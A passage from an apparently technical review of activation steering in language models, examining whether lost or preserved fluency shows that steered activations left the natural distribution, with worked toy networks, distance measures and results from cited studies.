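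Neither measure adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Adding the same steering vector to every activation shifts the mean and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the Fréchet distance is the vector's squared length and the Earth Mover's Distance is its length. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, a shift of 5 along either axis gives a Fréchet distance of 25 and an Earth Mover's Distance of 5.

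Distances between sets of activations also need a baseline, because two natural samples never match exactly. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between natural samples of 50,000 activations and found it was 0.22 in the smaller of their two Llama models and 2.60 in the larger. A distance of 2 would therefore be about nine times the baseline in the smaller model but below the baseline in the larger. Grant and colleagues also use the distance between natural samples as a baseline when they measure the Earth Mover's Distance for common interventions.

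### How the reference set changes the verdict

How informative a distance is depends on the natural activations it is measured against. Luo and colleagues use middle-layer activations from web text, taking one token per document and leaving out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This is a reasonable sample of general writing, but a steered chatbot answers questions in a particular format, so its activations could look unusual compared with web text only because they come from a chat.

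Unmodified models can also produce unusual activations when the text is unusual. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy at each layer. On ordinary text the estimate peaks in the middle layers, and on random text the peak is much lower. Activations that accompany garbled output may count as natural if the reference set includes random text, but if it contains only good prose, they may count as off-distribution because of the text the model is processing, even without an intervention.

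Token position matters for the same reason. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists three kinds of text from which researchers commonly collect activations for steering vectors: the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, and the answer alone. They may then use the last token or average over the sequence. Vogels and colleagues note that activations at answer tokens may be distributed differently from those at prompt tokens, and they build their reference set from the last token of each prompt. During generation, however, they apply the limit derived from this set at every token position, including those in the answer.

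What counts as a normal activation also depends on the layer and the model. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through a Llama, a Mistral and a Pythia model. In all three, the last token's activation grew longer from layer to layer, so a length that is normal late in the network would be abnormal early on. The average cosine between the activations of different passages was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral (an angle of about 78 degrees) and 0.8 in Pythia (about 37 degrees). Adding an equally long vector at right angles to an activation turns it by 45 degrees, which is more than the typical angle between two passages in Pythia but much less than the typical angle in Llama.

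### Length, combination and context

Doubling every entry of an activation gives it an unusual length but doesn't change its direction. Normalisation removes the change in length before the next component, but later contributions to the residual stream turn the longer vector less. For example, adding a contribution of length 5 at right angles turns an activation of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but turns one of length 20 by only about 14 degrees.

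An activation of normal length can still have an unnatural direction. Some steering methods rotate an activation without changing its length, but may leave it pointing in a direction that no natural activation does. Ordinary steering adds a vector, which usually changes both direction and length. For example, adding a perpendicular vector large enough to turn an activation by 45 degrees also makes it about 41% longer.

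Checking each entry separately can also miss an off-distribution activation. Researchers often use activation patching, in which they replace part of one activation with the corresponding part of another. Grant and colleagues show how this can combine natural parts into an unnatural whole. Suppose natural activations have two entries and fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is well outside the disc, at √2 times the radius from the centre, even though each entry is within its natural range.

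Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. In such a box, the value of one entry doesn't limit the others. In any other convex shape, exchanging certain entries between some pair of natural points produces a point outside the shape.

Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how an unnatural combination can change an answer. A layer computes h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ and decides by the sign of the result. In natural activations the first two entries are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends on the other two. The natural activation [1, 1, 1, 1] gives 1, and [3, 3, −1, −1] gives −1. Copying only the second entry of the second activation into the first gives [1, 3, 1, 1], which changes the result to −1. A researcher might conclude that the second entry carries the decision,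 although the network never uses it that way on natural activations. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models. A check on each entry's range would miss this case, but a full Mahalanobis distance would detect it, because the difference between the first two entries never varies in natural activations.

Measures applied to one activation at a time can't detect an activation that is normal in itself but in the wrong context. Suppose someone takes the activation at the last token of "The capital of France is" and puts it into a run on "The capital of Italy is", at the same layer and position. The model produces this vector on the France prompt, so its length, its combination of entries and its distance from other natural activations are all normal. But later layers still attend to the earlier tokens, whose activations represent Italy. Measures that compare sets of activations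 can also miss the problem, because swapping activations between the two prompts leaves the overall set unchanged.

Steering can create the same mismatch. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the effect of an added instruction as a shift in activations. The model writes a response with the instruction, and the shift is the difference between that response's activations with the instruction and without it. Adding this shift to the response tokens at one layer gives exactly the activations that the instruction would have caused there. But if the intervention doesn't change the original prompt's activations, later layers combine response activations from a run with the instruction and prompt activations from a run without it.

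Mishra and colleagues consider a vector chosen to make one steered activation equal to another prompt's natural activation. They prove that if the same vector also steers the next token, the two runs' activations differ at that token with probability one. Each activation in a steered text might be close to a natural one, even if no single prompt would produce the whole sequence.

### The evidence for an activation manifold

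Calling an activation "off-manifold" also implies that natural activations lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If they do, most steps lead away from the surface, and a short step off it could matter more than a long step along it.

Much of the evidence comes from estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on such a surface. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional cloud, a neighbour can lie in so many directions that the two distances are usually almost equal. The estimate is the reciprocal of the natural logarithm of their ratio, so a second neighbour that is 5% further away than the first indicates about 20 dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied TwoNN to six models whose activations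 have between 768 and 2,048 entries. The highest estimate in each model was between about 19 and 22, or 1–3% of the available dimensions.

Schulte and Rügamer give strong reasons to distrust these numbers. The estimators are known to underestimate high dimensions, and the error grows with the true dimension. A more basic problem is that the estimates rise through the early layers of all three of their language models. Most network layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they can't increase the intrinsic dimension of the data. The estimators therefore can't be measuring the true dimension, even with a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the activations' variance is spread across directions.

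They also point out that the true dimension is zero in every layer, because token sequences are countable and a countable set of points has dimension zero. Countability is also what makes steered activations unreachable. It means that natural activations can't fill a surface, but they could still lie near one, like grains of sand scattered on a sheet of paper.

More direct evidence comes from narrow tasks. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Weekdays and months formed loops in calendar order, and letters and ages formed open curves. Distances along the curve closely matched distances between the model's output probabilities,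 with correlations from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the same activations matched less closely, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.89. These correlations are better evidence than the fit itself, because a smooth curve can pass through any set of averages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports a curve, in activations that represent the mean of a distribution of numbers as that mean varies from 300 to 700.

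These results show curved structure for a few ordered concepts, which is a much weaker finding than a single surface containing the activations for all text. Activations for different kinds of input might instead lie on separate surfaces with different numbers of dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence for this in image data, but their results for language models don't settle whether it is true there.

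Even before the first layer, it seems doubtful that a model's representations lie on a smooth surface. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the vectors that represent tokens at this stage in four models. On a smooth surface, the number of tokens within a small distance of any given token should grow as a fixed power of that distance, and the power is the surface's dimension. In all four models, the power changed significantly around some tokens, which indicates sharp points, junctions or extreme curvature. They argue that such irregularities can persist to the output under certain conditions, but they didn't test activations from later layers, where most steering takes place. For those layers, the claim that an activation has left the manifold is best supported when a particular surface has been fitted to activations from stated prompts.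 For open-ended text, the existence of a single smooth surface is still an assumption.

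## Does lost fluency show that activations became unnatural?

Researchers who treat garbled text as a sign of unnatural activations rarely set out their reasoning in full. It needs four premises:

1. Natural activations concentrate in some region of the activation space.
2. Later layers make sensible predictions only from activations in or near that region.
3. The stronger an intervention is, the further it moves activations from the region.
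4. Nothing else about the intervention makes the text less fluent.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a way steering could garble text. To conclude that steering garbled a particular text in this way, one also needs premise 4.

Premise 1 requires only that natural activations be much more common in some regions of activation space than in others. This is true, because they vary far more in some directions than in others. The premise doesn't require them to lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, which is still an assumption for open-ended text. The other premises are less secure.

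### How later layers respond to displaced activations

Evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments that change an activation and measure the effect on later layers. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. In six models, small rotations had little effect, and larger ones had much more. Later layers therefore seem to absorb small disturbances but not large ones, which is roughly what the premise requires.

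The effect also depended heavily on direction. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating activations towards directions for wealth or gender disturbed the later layer more than rotating them by the same angle towards a random direction. The most sensitive directions changed the model's next-token predictions up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive ones.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared shifts of equal length at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Some went in a completely random direction, and others followed the difference between two real activations. The random shifts changed the predictions less, even though they should on average take an activation further from the natural distribution, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. This is because random shifts spread their length evenly over all directions, including many in which natural activations barely vary,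 whereas differences between real activations lie mostly along directions of high variation.

This experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they got worse. A shift along the difference between two real activations can carry meaning, so it may replace one sensible prediction with another. The result shows that distance from the natural distribution doesn't determine how much the predictions change, but distance might still determine the loss of fluency.

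Random vectors are a weak control. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original. When Lee and Heimersheim replaced the random directions with ones that varied as real activations do, most of the difference disappeared, although the results varied between layers. The reconstructions had looked unusually harmful partly because the model is so insensitive to random directions.

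Experiments that use random vectors to study damage also give conflicting results. In the deception experiments described earlier, random vectors left perplexity near its unsteered value, while the deception vectors raised it sharply. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random vectors did more collateral damage than learned ones when steering a model to do better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On two safety tasks, which kind did more damage depended on the model. If damage depended only on how far a vector moves the activations, vectors of equal length would not differ this much, with random ones sometimes doing less damage and sometimes more.

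### Whether stronger steering is always less natural

Adding a fixed vector at twice the strength moves an activation twice as far. Eshraghi and colleagues confirmed that displacement at the steered layer grows with strength. But displacement is the distance from where the activation started, while premise 3 concerns the distance from the natural region.

These distances can change in opposite directions. For a fixed steering vector, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a reference set is a quadratic function of the strength m. If that function is m² − 8m + 25, the distance is 5 at m = 0, falls to 3 at m = 4, and returns to 5 at m = 8. When no strength brings an activation within their distance limit, Vogels and colleagues choose the strength that brings it closest. Any fixed vector will carry an activation far away if m is large enough, so premise 3 holds for very strong steering, but it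 can fail at the moderate strengths that people use in practice.

The strength setting also doesn't show how far activations are from their normal distribution. Vogels and colleagues compared their method with MERA, which calculates a separate strength for each activation. On Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average strength was almost the same for three behaviours, but the perplexity of the text differed between them.

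| Behaviour | MERA's average strength | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.28 | 3.92 |
| Hallucination | 0.27 | 6.11 |
| Refusal | 0.28 | 18.10 |

Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's collapses to its larger strengths. The results for short-term rewards don't fit this explanation well, since a strength of 0.28 did no comparable harm there. But the vectors may differ in length, so the same strength may not move activations the same distance.

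*Creative Collision* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of vector lengths. It steers a model with two vectors, each for a different director's persona, both separately and in mixtures. A mixture is shorter than the vectors it combines if they point in different directions. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.71. At the highest strength, perplexity reached about 28 and 20 with the separate vectors but only 8 to 9 with the mixtures. *Creative Collision* explains this by saying that shorter vectors keep activations closer to the natural manifold, but it infers that closeness from the length. A shorter vector changes the persona and the scores of individual words less, and either of these could also explain the lower perplexity.

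### Xu and colleagues' model of the decline

Xu and colleagues put the whole argument into equations and fitted them to data. They separate a model's preference, its tendency towards a target concept, from its utility, its ability to give a coherent and valid answer. For each prompt, they take two ready-made answers: A_p, which expresses the concept, and A_n, which expresses its opposite. They assume that each answer's probability depends on two separate quantities: U, the probability of a valid answer whatever its leaning, and r, the probability of leaning towards the concept. Then

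P(A_p) = U r

P(A_n) = U (1 − r)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes U, and adding them removes r. With S for the sum of the two answers' probabilities, this gives two scores:

preference log-odds = log(P(A_p) / P(A_n))

utility log-odds = log(S / (1 − S))

Suppose a model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Its preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.10, and its utility log-odds are log(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, preference rises to 2.20 and utility falls to −3.89.

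To explain the fall in utility, Xu and colleagues assume that natural activations lie near a manifold and that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it is from there. They call this reliability validity. For positive strengths, they model its average as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply validity then falls. Negative strengths have their own three parameters. With m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 1 without steering, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.1 at m = 6.

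The predicted scores are then

utility log-odds = β_u D(m) + b_u

preference log-odds = (α_p m + β_p) D(m) + b_p

The constants β and b set the scale and baseline of each curve, and α_p measures how closely the steering direction matches the preference direction. Preference has an extra term, α_p m, because steering pushes directly towards the concept. Utility has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume the steering direction is roughly at right angles to the utility direction. In the model, steering can therefore reduce utility only by lowering validity. This is premise 4, which is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

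The experiments used Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. For each model and dataset, they tested two kinds of weight update, two LoRA adapters and three steering vectors, varying m and recording both scores.

The curves fitted closely. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. For utility, R² was at least 0.96 in all 42 combinations and above 0.97 in 37 of them. For preference, it was mostly above 0.95, with a low of 0.83.

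Xu and colleagues also checked whether curves fitted to the training examples predicted the scores on new ones. The curves for steering vectors usually did, with an average utility R² between 0.78 and 0.99. The curves for weight updates and adapters transferred less consistently. For one of Qwen's weight updates, the average R² was −1.14, which is worse than predicting the mean score every time.

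Even the good fits provide little evidence about the manifold, because the experiments never measured how far activations were from it. Xu and colleagues fitted m₊, L and p to the decline in utility, then interpreted the fitted values as facts about the manifold's position and shape. The same decline can't also serve as independent evidence that the activations left the manifold.

The formula is also flexible enough to fit many smooth declines, whatever caused them. Each utility curve has up to eight adjustable numbers: three for validity on each side of zero, a scale and a baseline. The preference formula can take very different shapes. At large m, its main term scales as m^(1 − 2p), so preference keeps rising if p is below 0.5, levels off if p is 0.5, and falls back if p is higher.

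One rival explanation, based on shifts in token odds, predicts the same shape at low strengths. If m₊ is 0, validity for small m is approximately 1 − p m²/L, so the loss grows with the square of the strength. The harm that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived from shifts in token odds grows in the same way, so a close fit in this range can't distinguish the two explanations.

Utility also sometimes improved slightly when m moved away from zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold". But they defined the manifold as the place where natural activations concentrate, and an unsteered activation is natural by definition. If m₊ can move to wherever utility is highest, it marks the best-performing activations rather than the most natural ones.

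The utility score isn't a direct measure of fluency either, because it adds up the probabilities of two prewritten answers. If a steered model favors a third answer, it can give both of them a lower probability, and its utility falls even if the third answer is fluent. The decline that Xu and colleagues model therefore includes garbling but may also include changes in content and style.

### Other causes of lost fluency

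Premise 4 fails if something other than an unnatural activation can make text less fluent, and there are at least four candidates.

A steered model may lose fluency because the target behaviour is itself rare or badly formed. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) notes that good but unusual writing can have high perplexity, so steering towards such writing should raise perplexity even if the steering works perfectly. Some coherence judges count hallucination as incoherence, which similarly penalises successful steering towards hallucination.

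Researchers can check whether the behaviour itself accounts for the lost fluency by prompting the model for the same behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, prompted answers were much more coherent than steered ones. They were also more relevant to the question, scoring 78.6 and 82.4 for two forms of prompting against 44.0 for steering. The behaviours therefore didn't require incoherent text. The comparison isn't quite equal for personality and misalignment traits, because steering sometimes produced more of the trait than prompting did.

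Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoid that complication. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest, then steered it towards honesty. With a fixed steering vector at its best setting, the model scored 75 for honesty and 89 for coherence. With an honest system prompt and no steering, it scored 93 and 95. The steered model was less honest and slightly less coherent, so more extreme behaviour doesn't explain the lost coherence.

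A steering vector can also directly raise the scores of particular tokens. Part of the vector stays in the residual stream and reaches the final matrix even if the layers in between don't respond to it. If that matrix converts the vector into higher scores for certain tokens, those tokens become more likely at every step. Suppose a token has a 1% probability and steering raises its score by 5. Its odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to 60%. If its score rises by 10, it becomes almost certain. The model then repeats the token even if every later layer is working normally.

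*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in models steered towards explaining things by analogy, which often begins with "imagine". At a strength of 2, Gemma's answers contained the word 37 to 40 times, and their quality ratings fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. In Llama, the count rose only to 4. A cleaned version of the vector reduced the collapse by 75–92% and preserved the quality of the analogies. This would be expected if part of the original vector promoted the word directly and the rest produced the analogies. But if cleaning also shortened the vector, the smaller displacement could account for some of the improvement.

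A strong push towards one word isn't unnatural in itself. After "Los", a model writing about California will often give "Angeles" a probability close to 1. A constant steering vector causes trouble because it gives the same push at every token, even where the grammar requires "the" or a comma.

More generally, a natural activation can do harm in the wrong context. Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations towards other real activations from unrelated text. Although this path ends at a natural activation, moving along it changed the model's predictions more than moving the same distance along the difference between two other real activations. They attribute much of the effect to the loss of the original activation, which the path gradually subtracts. That loss would matter for fluency, because the original activation carries information about the sentence the model is writing. They didn't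 generate text, so the experiment doesn't show how much fluency would suffer.

Small errors can also build up over a long answer. A language model reads its own earlier words, so an odd word makes later odd words more likely. If each token has a 1% chance of starting a collapse, 99% of one-token answers will avoid it, but only 13% of 200-token answers will. Vogels and colleagues observe that strong steering is generally acceptable in tasks with one-token answers but can lead to collapse in longer text. They suggest that repeated interventions gradually push activations out of distribution. The same pattern would appear if the intervention did equal harm at every token and earlier errors in the text led to more errors.

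Herbster and colleagues provide some evidence for this second account. They had a Llama model, steered towards compassion, hold ten-turn conversations with an unsteered copy that played a distressed person. With a fixed vector, the steered activations stayed about equally far along the steering direction from turn to turn, but the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9. Distance along the steering direction therefore can't explain the increase. The activations may have drifted in other directions, but the growing history of repetitive replies could have caused that drift. In shorter conversations with an honesty vector, repetition stayed below 5%, although that vector also displaced activations by a large and constant amount.

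Eshraghi and colleagues kept the steering strength constant and varied the fraction of tokens they steered. Perplexity and repetition both rose with that fraction. This is consistent with errors accumulating, but also with each unnatural activation reducing fluency independently.

The first bad word, from which later errors accumulate, could come from an off-distribution activation, a direct push on word scores, or a natural activation in the wrong place. Once the output has become a page of "like" and "totally", the text gives little indication of which was the cause.

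### Studies that measure distance and quality together

The most direct test of the inference would be to measure how far activations are from the natural distribution and check whether that distance predicts how fluent the text is. Several published studies come close to doing this, but none appears to report a correlation between distance and fluency for a model that writes ordinary language.

Herbster and colleagues measured both the size of the change to the activations and the cross-entropy of the steered text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. The unsteered model, given a well-behaved system prompt, scored the text. As they strengthened a fixed compassion vector, the activations moved steadily further from where they began, but cross-entropy was lowest at an intermediate strength, near the setting that worked best. Over part of the range, then, the text became more predictable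 as the activations moved further. With a fixed honesty vector, cross-entropy rose at high strengths.

Both measurements are imperfect tests of the argument. A scorer prompted for compassion will find compassionate text more predictable, so some of the improvement reflects successful steering rather than better prose. The model was also initially prompted to be dismissive, so moving its activations away from their original values may have brought them closer to those of an ordinary compassionate answer.

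The closest match comes from biology. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered ESM-2, a model that treats proteins as strings of amino acids, much as a language model treats text as strings of tokens. They steered with vectors for solubility and heat stability, and rescaled each steered activation to its original length. They measured pLDDT instead of fluency. pLDDT is a structure-prediction program's confidence score for whether the protein would fold into a definite shape.

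Their measure of naturalness is a squared Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between an activation's entries. Each activation has 1,280 entries, and a typical natural one scores about 1,200, while activations from random strings of amino acids score about 604. An activation with a score that low is therefore unnatural even though it is closer to the mean, just as the centre of a ring is the mean of the ring's points but does not lie on the ring.

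| Strength | Score (solubility) | pLDDT (solubility) | Score (heat stability) | pLDDT (heat stability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | 0.578 | 1,194 | 0.578 |
| 0.3 | 1,095 | 0.512 | 1,051 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 790 | 0.401 | 868 | 0.446 |
| 0.75 | 650 | 0.334 | 737 | 0.403 |
| 1 | 705 | 0.326 | 936 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 1,101 | 0.467 | 1,398 | 0.470 |

Across the eight steering strengths up to 1 that Zhang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the averages of the two measures, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.98 for solubility and 1.00 for heat stability. But steering strength affects both measures, so their averages would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

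The pattern does not hold at a strength of 2, where the scores return to the normal range but pLDDT remains well below its unsteered level. For heat stability, all these sequences passed the test that Zhang and colleagues use to reject unnatural ones. By this score, the activations were normal even though the proteins were poor. A different measure or layer might still have shown a problem.

Comparing sequences at one fixed steering strength removes strength as a common cause, so it gives better evidence that activations and quality are linked. When Zhang and colleagues steered for solubility at a strength of 0.5 and kept only the 16% of sequences with sufficiently natural scores, average pLDDT rose from 0.401 to 0.647. However, the same selection also raised the average for unsteered proteins, from 0.578 to 0.723, so the score selects better sequences even without steering.

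The low scores may be a result of the bad output rather than its cause. Zhang and colleagues calculated them by feeding each finished sequence back through the model, and a poor sequence is unusual input. The same would apply to a chatbot's activations halfway through a repetitive loop.

Measuring activations at the first steered token would avoid this, because no garbled text exists yet to distort them. If their distance from the natural distribution predicted which answers later lost fluency at a fixed steering strength, that would greatly strengthen the case for treating lost fluency as a sign of unnatural activations. Moving the activations back towards the natural range and checking whether fluency returns would test more directly whether unnatural activations cause the loss.

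## Does preserved fluency show that activations stayed natural?

Fluent text proves that activations are natural only if every off-distribution activation would damage the text. This condition fails in at least three cases. The activation may differ from a natural one only in ways that don't affect later layers. The shift may be small enough for later layers to compensate for it. Or the shift may trigger a computation that the unmodified model never performs but that happens to give the expected answer. A reader can't tell from the text alone which of these happened, or whether the activations were natural.

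### Shifted activations behind correct answers

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from their natural values. The first was a difference-in-means vector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meant to change which attribute the model links to which entity. They compared the steered activations with natural ones from prompts in which the entities or attributes were actually swapped. The second was a sparse autoencoder at layer 25 of the same model. They compared the autoencoder's reconstructions with the original activations.

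The third was distributed alignment search, which tests a proposed explanation of how a model solves a task. It learns new coordinates for the model's activations, in which one group of coordinates should hold a single variable from the explanation, such as whether a number exceeds a limit. The researcher then replaces that group's values with those from another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts.

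For all three methods, the Earth Mover's Distance between altered and natural activations was greater than the distance between two natural sets. Earlier work had reported that models usually gave the predicted answer under such interventions, so a model can answer as predicted even when its activations are measurably unnatural. The tasks were narrow, though, so this result concerns correct answers rather than the fluency of long texts. The greater distance also doesn't show that the difference matters, and Grant and colleagues say the methods may still be valid.

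### Differences that later layers ignore

In a transformer, every later layer reads the residual stream, so a shift that one matrix maps to zero may still change another's output. Grant and colleagues therefore define a "behavioural null-space" for the entire rest of the network. A shift belongs to it if adding the shift to every activation in a stated set, one at a time, leaves the final output unchanged.

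In one of their examples, two entries of an activation always rise and fall together, so one input gives [1, 1] and another gives [5, 5]. Later layers use the exact value of the first entry but only the sign of the second. Copying the second entry of [1, 1] into [5, 5] gives [5, 1]. The unmodified model never produces [5, 1], but the output is the same as for [5, 5], so no measure of the output can detect the change.

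### Small shifts that the network absorbs

Later layers may also respond so weakly to a shift that the output hardly changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) proposed that small disturbances to real activations should have this little effect. If so, a graph of the output against the size of the disturbance should start with a flat stretch, which they call an activation plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus by moving gradually from one natural activation to another. They took the last token's activations after the first layer for two prompts, A and B, and ran the model on prompt A with this activation replaced by

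A + α(B − A)

At α = 0 this is the original activation, and at α = 1 it is the one from prompt B. They tried 50 values of α and measured how far the final layer's activation moved. Some pairs of prompts called for different next words, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For these pairs, as α increased, the final layer's activation barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For pairs that differed only in a near-synonym or a similar small detail, it changed at a nearly constant rate.

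Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space has stable regions where the model makes almost the same predictions. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost none, so models learn the plateaus through training. Gemma was an exception in these tests, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations.

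Most activations along the path from A to B are artificial mixtures, but those on the flat stretches produce nearly the same predictions as a natural activation. The network's internals can also change a lot while its output changes little. The path between two unrelated prompts typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions, even though hundreds or thousands of internal units switched sign along the way.

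In their rotation experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared single concepts, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two. They recorded the angle at which a later layer's response passed a threshold. If x and y are the sizes of the push towards each concept, each divided by the size that passes the threshold alone, their model of the boundary is

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the boundary is a circle, so a mixture needs the same total push to reach it as either concept alone. Vectors for concepts gave an average p of 2.42, while three kinds of control direction averaged between 2.03 and 2.05. With p at 2.42, an equal mixture needs a total push about 6% larger than a single concept does, so the network tolerates mixtures slightly better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take this as a sign of error correction that protects meaningful directions, but they also consider that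 the network may return small off-manifold shifts to the manifold.

Plateaus alone can't explain why text stays fluent under successful steering. A shift that stays on the plateau has little effect on fluency, but it also has little effect on the behaviour being steered. To change that behaviour, a steering vector has to move the activation off the plateau and into another region where the model still writes well.

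*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed the activation at the first token of its answer towards refusal. They chose the steering strength at which later layers stretched the space around that activation least. The model refused to answer. The researchers didn't steer the later tokens, but the activations there tended to fall in the region that normally accompanies refusals. A single unnatural activation can therefore start a fluent text whose later activations look ordinary, although the opening words of the refusal would also have pushed the later activations towards that region.

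The same paper tests whether later layers make artificial activations more natural. The researchers generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so a Mahalanobis distance couldn't separate the two groups. They measured how much each activation's length changed as it passed through a block of layers. Natural activations grew moderately, while many of the artificial ones shrank. At the most informative layers, ranking activations by this change placed a random natural activation above a random artificial one in 96.5–99.7% of comparisons, depending on the model.

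As the artificial activations passed through more layers, the growth in their length approached the natural rate. The researchers interpreted this as gradual error correction. But an activation can grow at the natural rate and still differ from natural activations in other ways.

Artificial activations may also be less robust to small changes than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built activations from the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder and found that they lacked plateaus like those around real activations, where small changes barely affect the model's output. If steered activations are similar, a model could write fluently while being more sensitive than usual to further disturbance.

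### A correct answer from a silent unit

In the toy network that Grant and colleagues use to illustrate hidden pathways, the four entries of an activation, h₁ to h₄, feed three internal units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network's score is the sum of the three units, and any score above zero means class A. The steering vector is again [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

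| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A: [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B: [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after steering: [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after steering: [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

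For the first class-B input, steering works only through u₃, which is inactive on every natural activation. For the second, it works through u₁, which the network also uses for one of its natural class-A inputs. The vector therefore doesn't reproduce the network's usual way of recognising class A on the first input, but a reader couldn't tell this from the answers alone.

Grant and colleagues check their explanation by moving the steered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural class-A activations. The score falls to zero, and they conclude that the switch to class A depended on leaving the natural range. But the nearest point happens to be the midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are all exactly zero before ReLU. Every other point on the line scores above zero. The midpoint therefore belongs to class B, although it is the average of two class-A activations.

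This makes the check less informative than it seems. The check also sends the second steered input to the midpoint, so that input loses its class-A answer too, although it never used the silent unit. You can see the hidden pathway in the units' values, but this check can't isolate it. The midpoint also shows that averaging natural activations doesn't guarantee natural behaviour.

### A fault that appears only in some contexts

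Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a context value c that represents other information reaching the network. The class with the highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter:

score for A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

score for B = 0.25

score for C = u₃ + c − 1

For the first class-B input after steering, u₃ is 0.5 and the other units are zero. The scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. A wins the tie while c is 0.75 or less, so the intervention still appears to work. Once c exceeds 0.75, the answer becomes C.

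Without steering, u₃ is zero and C scores c − 1. B always scores 0.25, so C can't win until c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, C therefore wins only because of the steering. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. The same vector at the same strength is harmless on the second class-B input, because it leaves u₃ at zero and the threshold for C at 1.25.

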